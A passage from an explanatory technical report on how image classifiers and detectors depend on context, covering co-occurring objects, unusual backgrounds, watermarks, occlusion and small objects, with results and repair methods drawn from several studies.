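Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of photographs that contain each class, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both. The result is 1 if the two classes always appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, and −1 if they never appear together.

As an example with invented numbers, a collection has 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show a toaster and 1,000 a microwave. By chance, 10 photographs would show both. If 100 do, the ratio inside the first logarithm is 10 and p(a,b) is 0.001. With base-10 logarithms, the NPMI is 1/3, or about 0.33, so the pair is typical. If 10,000 photographs show a car, 100 of them would also show a toaster by chance. If only 10 do, the ratio is 0.1, p(a,b) is 0.0001, and the NPMI is −0.25.

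NPMI doesn't measure how rarely an object appears without its companion. If people appeared in half of the photographs, including all 1,000 photographs of skateboards, the NPMI of skateboards and people would be only 0.15. The toaster and the microwave have a higher NPMI, even though nine out of ten toasters in the example have no microwave nearby.

The measure agrees with people's expectations. Five people rated how often 200 pairs of objects appear together in real scenes, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with NPMI.

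### The gap on real photographs

Gairola and colleagues computed NPMI from COCO's training photographs and used it to sort the 5,000 validation photographs. For each target class, they labeled the 20% of eligible companions with the highest NPMI as typical and the 20% with the lowest NPMI as untypical. A photograph of a toaster, for example, went into the typical group if it showed at least one typical companion and no untypical ones, and into the untypical group if it showed at least one untypical companion and no typical ones. They then discarded typical photographs until the two groups were about the same size for each class, which left 465 typical and 389 untypical photographs.

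Every model scored lower on the untypical group.

| Model | Task | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, Swin-L | Detection | Average precision of boxes | 5.4 points |
| Grounding DINO | Detection | Average precision of boxes | 6.3 points |
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | Detection | Average precision of boxes | 9.5 points |
| DINOv3, linear probe | Classification | F1 | 8.6 points |
| CLIP | Classification | Average precision of photographs | 9.5 points |
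| OpenCLIP | Classification | Average precision of photographs | 11.0 points |

The 9.5 points for CLIP and for Co-DINO with ResNet-50 don't mean that the two rely equally on companions, because detectors and classifiers are scored on different tasks. Detectors have to draw a box around each object as well as name it, so a badly placed box can lower their score, while classifiers only have to name the objects present. The linear probe on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, trains only a new last layer on top of the model. Its F1 score combines the share of objects it finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

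CLIP and OpenCLIP can be compared because their networks are the same size and their scores are of the same kind. OpenCLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs and CLIP on 400 million, yet OpenCLIP has the wider gap. The 1.5-point difference is small given so few photographs, but it is no evidence that more data solves the problem. On ObjectNet, by contrast, CLIP's large training collection seemed to help it recognise objects in odd positions. A larger collection adds more views of a toaster, but if most of the new toasters are also in kitchens, it does little to help a model separate the toaster from its usual companions.

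### How firm are these gaps?

The real photographs cover 64 of the 80 classes, and 28 of those classes have fewer than three untypical photographs. Average precision is averaged over classes, so one difficult photograph can noticeably change the result.

Gairola and colleagues also varied how extreme a companion had to be. We would expect the gap to widen as the typical companions become more typical and the untypical ones rarer. For Co-DINO with ResNet-50 and standard training, it didn't do so steadily:

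| Share of companions at each end | Gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9.2 points |
| 40% | 5.1 points |
| 30% | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 9.2 points |
| 10% | 4.9 points |

The gap appeared at all five settings, but its size depended heavily on the setting. The headline figures use the 20% setting, which gave the largest gap, or one within 0.1 points of it, for all eight training methods in this test. The average over the five settings, 6.5 points, may be a better estimate for this detector than 9.2.

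The classes with the most and fewest typical companions were also identified from COCO itself. When Gairola and colleagues instead ranked the pairs by their NPMI in Objects365, another photograph collection, the gaps on COCO shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but never disappeared. They also tested models on Objects365's own photographs, with about 4,000 in each group. Using the Objects365 NPMI, the same Co-DINO model had a gap of 4.6 points, and a DINOv3 classifier trained on COCO had a gap of 7.9 points. These larger samples make chance an unlikely explanation for the effect.

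The cause of the gap is less certain. Gairola and colleagues did not check whether the target objects were equally large and equally visible in the typical and untypical real photographs. A dog pictured with a spoon is probably indoors, perhaps partly behind a table, while a dog with a frisbee is probably in the open. Some of the gap could therefore arise because too little of the object is visible. An untypical photograph also differs from a typical one in two ways at once, since it both lacks the object's most usual companions and contains an unusual one.

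### Artificial scenes with up to five companions

Many pairs of objects never appear together in real photographs. To test such pairs, Gairola and colleagues generated STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 artificial scenes. Most show a target object with one to five companions, either all typical or all untypical, and some show the object alone. Another group mostly combines objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs, such as a toaster and a giraffe.

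For most scenes, a small language model planned where the objects should go and wrote a caption. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then drew the scene from the caption. Other networks outlined the objects and checked for missing or unwanted ones, and only 44.6% of the scenes passed.

The captions specified uncluttered scenes with every object in full view, so hidden objects probably explain little of the gap here. Size also explains little of it, because in scenes with the same number of companions, the median object size differed between the typical and untypical groups by less than 0.7% of the picture's area. The full-view requirement also excludes the sock under the shoe. Even a fully visible sock beside a shoe would count as typical, because the two often appear together.

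The linear probe on DINOv3 had a gap of 10.8 points when the object was alone and only the background varied, and 37.2 points when the object had four companions. CLIP's and OpenCLIP's gaps also grew with each companion, while Co-DINO's levelled off at about 8 points. Grounding DINO's gap averaged only 2.4 points, but the model was used to help select the scenes, which may have raised its scores. LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about pictures, had smaller gaps that did not grow with the number of companions, but they were measured with a different kind of F1 score.

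Gairola and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv3, training the whole network on COCO instead of only a new last layer. The fine-tuned model's F1 scores show how much an object's usual companions contribute to recognizing it.

| Companions | Typical scenes | Untypical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| One | 91.0% | 79.2% |
| Two | 89.2% | 64.2% |
| Three | 88.3% | 54.0% |
| Four | 88.6% | 48.0% |

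This network did as well on objects alone as on objects with one typical companion, whether the background was ordinary or strange. Its score fell only when unusual companions appeared. In the log-odds formula from the start of the report, a missing companion would make the context term roughly neutral, and an unusual one would make it count against the right answer. The network could learn this from COCO, where a car in a photograph is evidence that there is no toaster. In Hard ImageNet, by contrast, networks did worse on skis without snow and skiers, but the objects there were smaller and harder to see.

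F1 may exaggerate the decline. An object counts as found only if the network gives it a probability of at least 50%. A toaster whose probability falls from 60% to 45% therefore becomes a miss, even if the network still ranks it far above every absent object. When a scene contains five unusual objects, each can lower the probability of the others.

### What people see in the same scenes

The generator might simply draw objects badly when it has to combine unlikely things, so Gairola and colleagues asked people to list everything they could identify in 200 scenes, without telling them what to look for. Half the scenes showed an object alone, and half showed it with companions it never appears with in COCO.

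| | Object alone | With never-seen companions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 97.3% | −1.0 point |
| DINOv3, ordinary fine-tuning | 98.0% | 67.0% | −31.0 points |

The figures are recall, the share of scenes in which the person or model named the target object. People and the network did almost equally well on objects alone, so the strange companions must account for nearly all of the difference between them. The scenes came from an early version of the benchmark with less strict filtering, which makes the people's high score more impressive. The result for people comes from three volunteers. The researchers excluded a fourth, whose recall also fell by one point, because that volunteer approved every scene on most questions in a separate quality check.

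The experiment rules out the possibility that nobody could recognise the objects, but not that the networks failed because of small flaws in texture or lighting that people ignore. Further training with real objects provides better evidence on the second possibility.

### Pasting cars into kitchens

If a network has learned from COCO that cars and toasters don't appear together, training it on pictures that contain both should weaken that association. Gairola and colleagues started from two existing methods that paste extra objects into training photographs without trying to choose unusual combinations. Simple Copy-Paste takes outlined objects from other photographs, and X-Paste uses a stock of real and generated cut-outs.

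Their own method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, does. It takes the largest object in a photograph, of class a, and pastes in an object of class j with probability

P(j | a) ∝ exp[β(1 − NPMI(a, j))/2].

Classes with a lower NPMI are more likely to be chosen. With the chosen setting, β = 3.5, and the invented counts above, a photograph of a toaster would receive a car about 2.8 times as often as a microwave. It would receive a class that never appears with toasters about ten times as often as a microwave.

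Gairola and colleagues first trained a network partway with one of the existing pasting methods. They finished its training with the new sampling rule and 7,805 extra scenes of unusual pairs, made by the same process as STRANGE-Bench. They then averaged its weights with those of a network that had completed its training with ordinary pasting.

For the fine-tuned DINOv3, the gap fell from 5.5 to 3.9 points on real photographs and from 22.2 to −0.8 on the artificial scenes. The negative gap means it did slightly better on untypical scenes. The next table shows how much of the reduction came from pasting alone. "Never-seen pairs" gives the F1 score on scenes that combine objects that never appear together in COCO.

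| Training | Real, typical | Real, untypical | Real gap | Artificial gap | Never-seen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 74.3% | 5.5 points | 22.2 points | 62.6% |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 78.8% | 75.1% | 3.7 points | 4.3 points | 86.5% |
| X-Paste | 80.2% | 76.1% | 4.1 points | −0.7 points | 95.0% |
| X-Paste with the new method | 80.6% | 76.8% | 3.9 points | −0.8 points | 96.1% |

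Almost all of the improvement came from pasting objects at random. Over four training runs, the real gap averaged 4.2 points for plain X-Paste and 4.1 for the new method. Random pasting already produces many unusual combinations, because most pairs of classes rarely appear in the same photograph. The new method raised scores slightly on both groups, and overall F1 rose from 81.9% with ordinary training to 82.5%, so the smaller gap did not come from doing worse on typical photographs.

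The Simple Copy-Paste row is the most informative about why the classifiers fail. Its network was trained only on real cut-outs, with no generated images, yet its artificial gap fell by about four-fifths. Since training on new combinations of real objects closed most of the gap, flaws in the generated images can't explain much of it. The cut-outs also added no new objects, so too little variety in the objects' forms is an unlikely explanation.

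### Why the artificial gap closed and the real one did not

The difference arises partly because between 39% and 64% of the target-companion pairs in the untypical artificial scenes never appear together in COCO's training photographs, whereas every untypical pair in the real test had appeared together at least once. The artificial gap was therefore larger to begin with, and pasting supplied the combinations that ordinary training lacked.

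The artificial scenes are also easier because they show the object large and in full view. Once the companions no longer count against the object, the network can recognize such a toaster with little difficulty. In a real photograph, the toaster may be small, dark or half hidden behind a loaf of bread. If toasters like this are more common in untypical photographs than in typical ones, changing the companions in training won't close the part of the gap they cause.

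Using the benchmark's own generator in training could have given the new method an unfair advantage. The extra training scenes contained only 40 of the 80 classes, so Gairola and colleagues repeated the test on 3,234 benchmark scenes without any of those classes. The new method still scored 95.9% on never-seen pairs, against 95.3% for plain X-Paste, and both had a gap of −1.1 points. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on training with generated scenes of the same classes, though the network could still have adapted to the generator's style.

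To test for that, they redrew some scenes with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The new method kept its lead in both detectors. With Co-DINO, the gap with three companions was 1.8 points for the new method and 2.8 for plain X-Paste. But only 67 typical and 67 untypical scenes of this kind passed the filtering, and the second generator is closely related to the first. It also appears to have produced X-Paste's generated cut-outs, so it was not new to these networks. A generator from another developer would be a better test.

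The benefit hardly carried over to Objects365, a second collection of real photographs, where the fine-tuned DINOv3 had a gap of 7.9 points after ordinary training and 7.7 with X-Paste and the new method. The choice of metric also matters. When Gairola and colleagues used average precision instead of F1 to choose β, the DINOv3 trained with the chosen setting still had a gap of 9.2 points on COCO's real photographs, though only 0.5 on the artificial scenes. They give no matching figure for ordinary training, so the improvement on that measure is unknown.

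They also tried the opposite repair, close to the one Shetty and colleagues had used. In training photographs with exactly two classes of object, they erased one and kept only the label of the other. The artificial gap fell slightly, from 20.0 to 18.2 points, but the real gap rose from 4.8 to 5.2, and F1 on never-seen pairs fell from 67.2% to 65.8%. Erasing companions had helped the older classifier with objects that stood alone, but it does little for a toaster beside a car, because the two still never appear together in training.

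## Background and co-occurring object tested together, and attempts at repair

A photograph that shows something against an unusual background often has an unusual object beside it too, so a classifier that fails on the photograph could be relying on either the background or the other object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures, to measure reliance on each separately and on both together. Each picture shows a car in the centre, another object on the right and a scene behind them. The classifier must decide whether the car is an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck.

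The backgrounds and objects are also either urban or country. Alleys and crosswalks are urban backgrounds, and forest roads are country ones. Fire hydrants and stop signs are urban objects, and cows and horses are country ones. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the pictures, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%, which is 20 of the 8,000. In the test set, all the combinations are equally common.

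### When both cues point the wrong way

Li and colleagues measured 97.6% accuracy for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, weighting each combination of background and co-occurring object by its frequency in the training data. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower when only the co-occurring object was unusual, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

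The same kinds of car appear in every combination, always in the centre of the picture. Narrow coverage, hidden objects and wrong labels therefore can't explain the differences, and the network must rely on both the background and the co-occurring object. The figures don't show which matters more, because each combination has only about 250 test pictures and the 4-point difference between the two smaller falls in accuracy amounts to about ten pictures.

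When both cues are odd, accuracy falls by far more than the other two falls added together. It drops to 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The log-odds formula from the start of the report can explain this. A cue that matches the class in 95% of pictures gives odds of 19 to 1. When one cue matches and the other doesn't, they cancel out and the prediction depends on the car. When neither matches, together they give odds of 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, in favour of the wrong class, and few cars look distinctive enough to outweigh that. A test that makes only one cue odd can therefore badly underestimate how much a network depends on context.

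### Suppressing one cue at a time

If a network relies on two cues, training it to ignore one should remove part of the problem. Li and colleagues tried this with several existing methods, including Madras and Zemel's, which concentrates on the worst-performing combination and needs context labels. They gave it labels for the background, the co-occurring object or both. The table converts the drops they report into accuracies.

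| Context labels used in training | Weighted average | Only background odd | Only object odd | Both odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Background labels made the network more accurate on images with unusual backgrounds but much less accurate on images with unusual co-occurring objects. Labels for the co-occurring objects had the reverse effect. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which one mole pops up as the player hits another.

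Methods that try to infer the groups without labels had the same problem. One of them, EIIL, infers the groups from a first network that has trained only briefly. After one pass through the training data, the first network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and with the co-occurring object in 60.6%. Groups inferred at that stage mostly reflected the background, and the final network lost 4.2 points on odd backgrounds but 24.7 on odd objects. After a second pass, the first network followed the two cues about equally. When the groups were inferred at that point, the final network lost 21.5 points on odd backgrounds and 6.8 on odd objects.

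Li and colleagues avoided the trade-off with their own method, Last Layer Ensemble. It trains several last layers on the same features, each on pictures altered in one way, such as by swapping the background or the co-occurring object. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the last layers' outputs accordingly. The drops in accuracy shrank to 2.1 points for odd backgrounds, 2.7 for odd objects and 5.9 for both. The network could therefore learn from these training pictures to tell the cars apart, but only because the researchers already knew which cues to alter.

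### Greater reliance or lost support?

A wider gap for odd objects suggests that the network has begun to rely more on the object. Another explanation, from *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), is that the network has lost a cue that happened to be helping it.

Suppose the car favours the right class by 10 to 1, the background favours it by 19 to 1, and the co-occurring object favours a wrong class by 19 to 1. The background and the object cancel out, so the network answers correctly. If it learns to ignore the background, the object outweighs the car by 19 to 10, and the network makes a new error even though the object has the same weight as before. The same repair helps when both cues favour the wrong class. For example, a more distinctive car that favours the right class by 50 to 1 is outweighed by the two cues together but outweighs the object alone.

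Alavi proves that, in a simplified linear model with independent cues, neutralising more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst combination but can lower it on others. In simulations with 19,200 cases, accuracy changed in the predicted direction 99.4% of the time. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks, though the proof doesn't cover them.

The UrbanCars results mostly fit this account. Training with labels for one cue lowered accuracy when only the other cue was odd but raised it when both were. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, is an exception. It roughly tripled the drop in accuracy on odd backgrounds, to 45.0 points, and lowered accuracy with both cues odd from 28.4% to 10.1%. Losing a helpful cue can't explain a worse result when neither cue was helping, so CutMix probably did make the network rely more on the background.

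### Cartons with a watermark

ImageNet's "carton" class, which covers cardboard boxes, contains a naturally occurring spurious feature. Many of its training photographs have a Chinese watermark across the middle that names a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the validation photographs of cartons has this watermark, and ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

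To test whether the watermark was responsible, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by laying a transparent one over every ImageNet validation photograph. The watermark's characters spell the Chinese word for "shortcut", which has nothing to do with boxes. ResNet-50 classified 20 more of the 50 carton photographs correctly, a rise of 40 points. Its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and some of the new errors came from labelling other things, such as a goldfish, "carton".

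The watermark was the only change, so it must have caused these shifts. It's less certain that the lack of a watermark caused the original errors on cartons. Adding one raises the "carton" score of any photograph, including one of a box that the network had missed because the box was crushed or partly hidden. A better test would be to train the same network on cartons without watermarks and see whether accuracy on the unmarked validation photographs improved.

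The watermark affects other classes too. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (*Mark My Words*, 2023) added random strings of characters to 998 ImageNet photographs and checked which class scores could distinguish the marked copies from the originals. They tested 20 networks with Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and with numerals. The classes most sensitive to Latin letters included "web site" and "book jacket", which often do contain text. Chinese characters had a stronger effect, including on classes with no obvious link to writing, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". This effect on other classes may be why ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, since its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, which seems too little to explain the fall.

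Larger training collections reduced the effect but did not remove it. In tests of CLIP models that had not been further trained on ImageNet, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points and lowered overall accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web collection used to train some of these models. A bigger collection can contain the same association, as with toasters and kitchens.

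The researchers also looked for the Whac-A-Mole effect on ImageNet, but the evidence there is weaker. Training on pictures with altered textures or backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs. Adding watermarks to random training photographs cut the effect to 14 points and barely changed reliance on the background.

### Swapping the backgrounds automatically

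Many repairs depend on the rare training pictures in which the usual association breaks down, such as the 20 in UrbanCars with both cues odd. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, make such pictures instead. Their method works as follows:

1. A person divides a few hundred training pictures into a 16-by-16 grid and marks the squares that contain the object.
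2. A small network learns from these examples and separates object from background in all the other training pictures. It uses a strict threshold to cut out objects, so that little background comes with them, and a separate one for backgrounds, so that no piece of the object stays behind.
3. An image-generating network fills the hole in each background.
4. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts the cut-out objects and pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The classifier learns to name the object in these composites.

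The finished classifier takes ordinary pictures and needs no cutting out.

The main test used Waterbirds, the artificial set of birds on land or water mentioned earlier. Its training set has 4,555 birds on their usual background and 240 on the opposite one. Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 with and without those 240 pictures. Each time, they measured its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classified least accurately.

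| Training method | With the 240 pictures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Concentrating on the worst combination | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier method with exact outlines of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated Background Swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% |

These results support the claim that the method works even when no picture in the original training set breaks the association. The program makes many pictures that do break it, and the classifier learns from those. The method uses information about which part of a picture is the bird instead of information about which birds appear in odd places. Marking 287 pictures took one person a little over four hours.

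This approach has an advantage on Waterbirds because the test pictures are also cut-out birds on new backgrounds. The gains on two sets of generated images are better evidence, since a generator drew each of those scenes whole, though none of these tests used ordinary photographs. On pictures of four types of vehicle whose usual settings changed between training and testing, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On pictures of dogs, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 51.3% to 64.3% in the hardest of six tests, but in the easiest it was no better than with ordinary training (88.9% against 89.1%).

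Filling the holes with the average colour of the background, instead of a generated scene, lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by only about 2 points, so the method's success doesn't depend on realistic filling. Accuracy fell sharply when the marked squares left out parts of the bird, but only slightly when they included some background.

### What the swap changes

The swap doesn't establish that the background caused the original failures, because it changes other things too. The program cuts out only the target object and treats everything else in the picture as background. If it worked as intended on UrbanCars, it would swap out a stop sign along with the street behind it. The repair would then break both associations at once, and its success couldn't show which of them had mattered.

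The second change is to the objects themselves. Roder and Schweighofer found that rotating, resizing and shifting the cut-outs improved the results further. These alterations also remedy narrow coverage by showing the network more poses and sizes. An experimenter could isolate the background's share of the improvement by applying the same alterations but pasting each bird back onto its usual kind of background.

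The swap would also leave some cues in place. For example, the program would cut out a watermark printed across a carton and paste it along with the carton. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their method doesn't address spurious features entangled with the object.

### Removing a cue inside the network

Another kind of repair leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and intervenes while it processes a picture. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, first traced how long a cue can still be removed during processing. Using a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 trained on Waterbirds or UrbanCars, they ran each picture through the network twice, once unchanged and once with a cue altered. They altered background cues by replacing the scene with one of the opposite kind, and removed co-occurring objects by restoring the background behind them.

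They then returned to the run on the original picture and stopped it at one layer. At the positions the cue had occupied, they replaced the network's internal values with those from the other run, and let the calculation continue. They measured the result as

W = [s(x) − s(l)] / [s(x) − s(x′)],

where s(x) is the original picture's score for the class the network chose, s(x′) is the score for that class with the cue changed in the picture, and s(l) is the score after the replacement at layer l. If W is 1, the replacement has the same effect as changing the picture. If W is 0, it has no effect.

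The replacement worked in early layers but not in later ones. Wang and Lu call a cue locked in once W stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. This happened in 86% to 93% of the cases, typically about 60% of the way through the network. In most cases, the cue's traces had begun to spread to other positions before it locked in.

The paper's subtitle states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". Wang and Lu left the cue in the picture and removed it partway through the calculation, at its original position only. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a network still responds to a shoe erased from the photograph. Some lock-in is unavoidable, because ViT-B/16 computes its answer from the class token, which Wang and Lu never replaced. Changing the image patches after the last layer therefore can't affect the answer. The informative result is how early the cue's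 influence spreads beyond its original position, since a repair that acts on that position near the end of the network will come too late.

The repair method, Evidence Reset, chooses a layer before lock-in for each picture and reconstructs what the network's values there would have been without the cue. Averaged over the two networks, it raised accuracy on the worst combination in UrbanCars from 47.7% to 77.3%. Using the same layer for every picture gave 73.9%, and removing the cue from the picture itself gave 63.8%.

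The classifier's weights stayed fixed during this repair, so the gain suggests that the network already had useful features for the cars but the context was overriding them. That would rule out narrow coverage as the main cause here. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the added component was trained on the correct labels and could use the parts of the picture showing the car, so it may have learned to recognise cars itself. The repair also needs someone to mark the cue in each new picture.

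### Classes with several spurious features

If neutralising one cue reduces a classifier's errors, that is good evidence that the cue contributed to them. The cue may have contributed even if the errors remain, because another cue may be strong enough to produce them by itself. For example, neutralising only the background in the ordinary UrbanCars network would still leave many pictures misclassified when both the background and the co-occurring object are untypical. An experimenter who looked only at those pictures might wrongly conclude that the background had played little part.

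This is a practical problem for ImageNet, where classes such as soup bowls and sunglasses have several spurious features. If three independent cues each matched the class in 95% of photographs, all three would fail to match in only one photograph in 8,000. A class with 1,300 training photographs would probably have none, so methods that rely on such photographs would have no examples to use.

A repair doesn't have to remove every cue. In Alavi's model, it has to remove enough of them that the object outweighs those that remain, and the most efficient order is from the strongest cue to the weakest. Any remaining cue still makes the repair more fragile. Automatic editing sometimes damages the object, so that its visible features suggest the wrong class while the label stays the same. The share of edited pictures with this fault must stay below

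δ* = [p − σ(R)] / (2p − 1),

where p is the share of undamaged pictures in which the object's own features point to the right class, R is the sum of the log-odds of the remaining cues, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. If p is 99% and one 95% cue remains, the repair fails once about 4% of the edits are faulty. If no cue remains, the limit is 50%.

How many cues a repair can safely leave in place also depends on how much of the object is visible. If the shoe still influences the classifier after a repair, the classifier may recognize a sock in full view, but not one with only a strip of fabric showing.

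## Partly hidden, small, rotated and unusual objects

ImageNet contains few photographs like that of the covered sock. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation photographs with three typical ones from the same class and marked which of sixteen listed differences they saw. They marked "object blocking", where another object covers part of the target, for only 219 photographs. They marked "person blocking", which includes a hand holding the object, for 105, and "partial view", where the edge of the picture cuts the object off, for 1,504.

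The typical photographs were the three in each class that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. Most photographs differ from these in several ways, so the annotators described the main difference in words as well as ticking factors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then used a language model to pick the ticked factor closest in meaning to the description as each photograph's main factor. Object blocking was the main factor in 80 photographs and person blocking in 60.

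### Error ratios for hidden objects

To see which factors go with mistakes, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues computed an error ratio for each:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy).

A ratio of 2 means that the classifier is wrong twice as often on these photographs as on all photographs. The study covered about 2,200 models. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had its three highest ratios, all between 2.02 and 2.11, on photographs where something blocked the object, the texture was unusual, or the object was an unusual subtype of its class. The transformer therefore misclassified about a third of the photographs with a blocked object, compared with 16% of all photographs.

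With 80 photographs, that is about 27 errors where 13 would be expected. Allowing for chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7, so blocked objects are almost certainly harder, but we can't say by how much. These 27 errors are only about 0.3% of the roughly 8,000 the transformer made on the whole validation set.

Person blocking had the fourth-highest ratio for this transformer. Partial view and background ranked near the bottom, and pose ranked last. In ResNet-50s trained with different amounts of random cropping, the ratio was about 0.7 to 0.8 for pose, just above 1 for background and about 1.0 to 1.4 for partial view.

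An upside-down chair or a cow on a beach may still be hard to classify, despite the low figures for pose and background. Annotators ticked each factor for more than 70% of the photographs, because hardly any two photographs share a pose or a background. A dog facing left counts as a different pose if the typical dogs face right. Photographs in which pose is the main factor are also easier than average, because nothing more striking, such as a shoe in front of the object, sets them apart.

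### What the covering object adds

Part of the object is missing in both partial view and object blocking, but in object blocking, another object covers the missing part. The ratio for object blocking is much higher, which suggests that the covering object itself adds to the problem, perhaps because it has its own class, as a shoe does.

Another explanation is that networks usually train on randomly cropped photographs, which often cut off part of the object, so they get plenty of practice with partial views and hardly any with blocked objects. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues confirmed that stronger cropping in training lowered the ratio for partial views, which fits the narrow coverage explanation. The blocked objects may also have had less in view, but the annotators didn't record how much of each object was missing.

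Labels may also explain part of the difference. Other researchers had reassessed ImageNet's labels, listing every acceptable class for each photograph, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues plotted accuracy by factor under both sets of labels. Their plots seem to order the factors from hardest to easiest. Object blocking is third under the original labels and twelfth under the reassessed ones, while person blocking moves from eighth to fourth. Many of the apparent errors on blocked objects may therefore be cases where the classifier named the covering object and the original label was for the one behind it. A hand has no ImageNet class, so reassessed labels can't account for errors on a held object in the same way.

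These rankings are based on only 80 and 60 photographs, so they could easily change, and finer comparisons are unreliable. For example, DINO, a self-supervised transformer, had an error ratio of 12.9 for blocked birds, probably because there were only a handful of these photographs and it misclassified all of them.

Error ratios can also mislead when comparing old and new models. Suppose a better model lowers the overall error rate from 40% to 16% and the error rate on blocked objects from 60% to 33%. Its ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.1, even though it recognises far more blocked objects. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ratios grew with model size in one family of networks, EfficientNet. Larger training datasets raised accuracy on all the factors, and models trained on them also had lower ratios for objects blocked by a person.

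Newer models still have trouble with occlusion, at least when asked about it directly. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested 22 models that accept both pictures and text. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27.4 points below people. On the harder tasks, no model scored above 50.0, compared with 84.8 for people and 25.0 for guessing. These questions test whether a model understands which objects are behind others, so a model could fail them and still name a partly hidden object correctly.

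### Small objects, in the centre and in the corner

A small object can also provide too little evidence. In ImageNet, the box around the object covers about half of the picture on average, and its centre is usually near the middle of the frame. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied both the size and the position of objects. They cut out the contents of each object's box and filled the hole with an image-generating network. They then shrank the cut-out to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, either on its own filled-in background or on one from another photograph.

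The table shows the top-1 accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 80.2% on the original photographs. The "after" columns show its accuracy after further training on equal numbers of pictures from all twelve combinations of size, position and background.

| Box's share of picture | Background | Centre, before | Corner, before | Centre, after | Corner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Own | 45.8% | 36.7% | 62.3% | 60.8% |
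| 6% | Random | 11.8% | 6.8% | 54.6% | 54.5% |
| 14% | Own | 62.2% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| 14% | Random | 23.4% | 24.2% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| 25% | Own | 72.4% | 70.2% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| 25% | Random | 55.9% | 55.6% | 75.3% | 75.5% |

Before the further training, a random background lowered accuracy on centred objects by about 17 percentage points at the largest size and 34 at the smallest. This is roughly what we would expect from the log-odds formula at the start of the report. A smaller object provides less evidence for the right class, so the same background is more likely to outweigh it. A smaller box also leaves more of the background visible.

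Position mattered much less than size. Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by at most 9 points, and in some cases not at all. Even this small effect may not be due to position alone, because the filled-in hole in the background is usually in the middle, and moving the object to the corner exposes it.

The test on random backgrounds is also flawed, because Fatima and colleagues pasted whole boxes instead of exact cut-outs, so each object kept a strip of its old surroundings. The strip matches the object's own background but clashes with a random one, which may lower accuracy whatever the new scene shows. In ImageNet-9, most of the accuracy lost to pasting was lost even when the new background came from the same class. But the clash can't easily explain why the drop doubles as the object shrinks, since a smaller box has a shorter edge.

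The background made a large difference. In a second test, animals from ten classes, nearly all dogs, were pasted onto backgrounds from classes such as snorkel, volleyball and geyser, which classifiers often identify even without the object. When the animals were at their smallest and in the corner, the ResNet-50 recognised none of them on these backgrounds and 29.6% on their own backgrounds. ConvNeXt-Base, the best of five networks, recognised 1.0% and 38.6% respectively.

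### Repairs when size and position vary

Fatima and colleagues then tried methods designed to reduce reliance on context. They fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on 400 pictures per class. Of these, 320 were easy, with medium or large objects on their own backgrounds. The remaining 80 included the hard ones, with small or medium objects on random backgrounds.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hard pictures from 16.5% to 57.6%. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group raised it only slightly, to 59.8%, and lowered accuracy on the easy pictures from 74.8% to 72.5%. A method called Just Train Twice, which trains the network again with extra copies of the pictures it got wrong, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on every group and scored 46.5% on the hard pictures.

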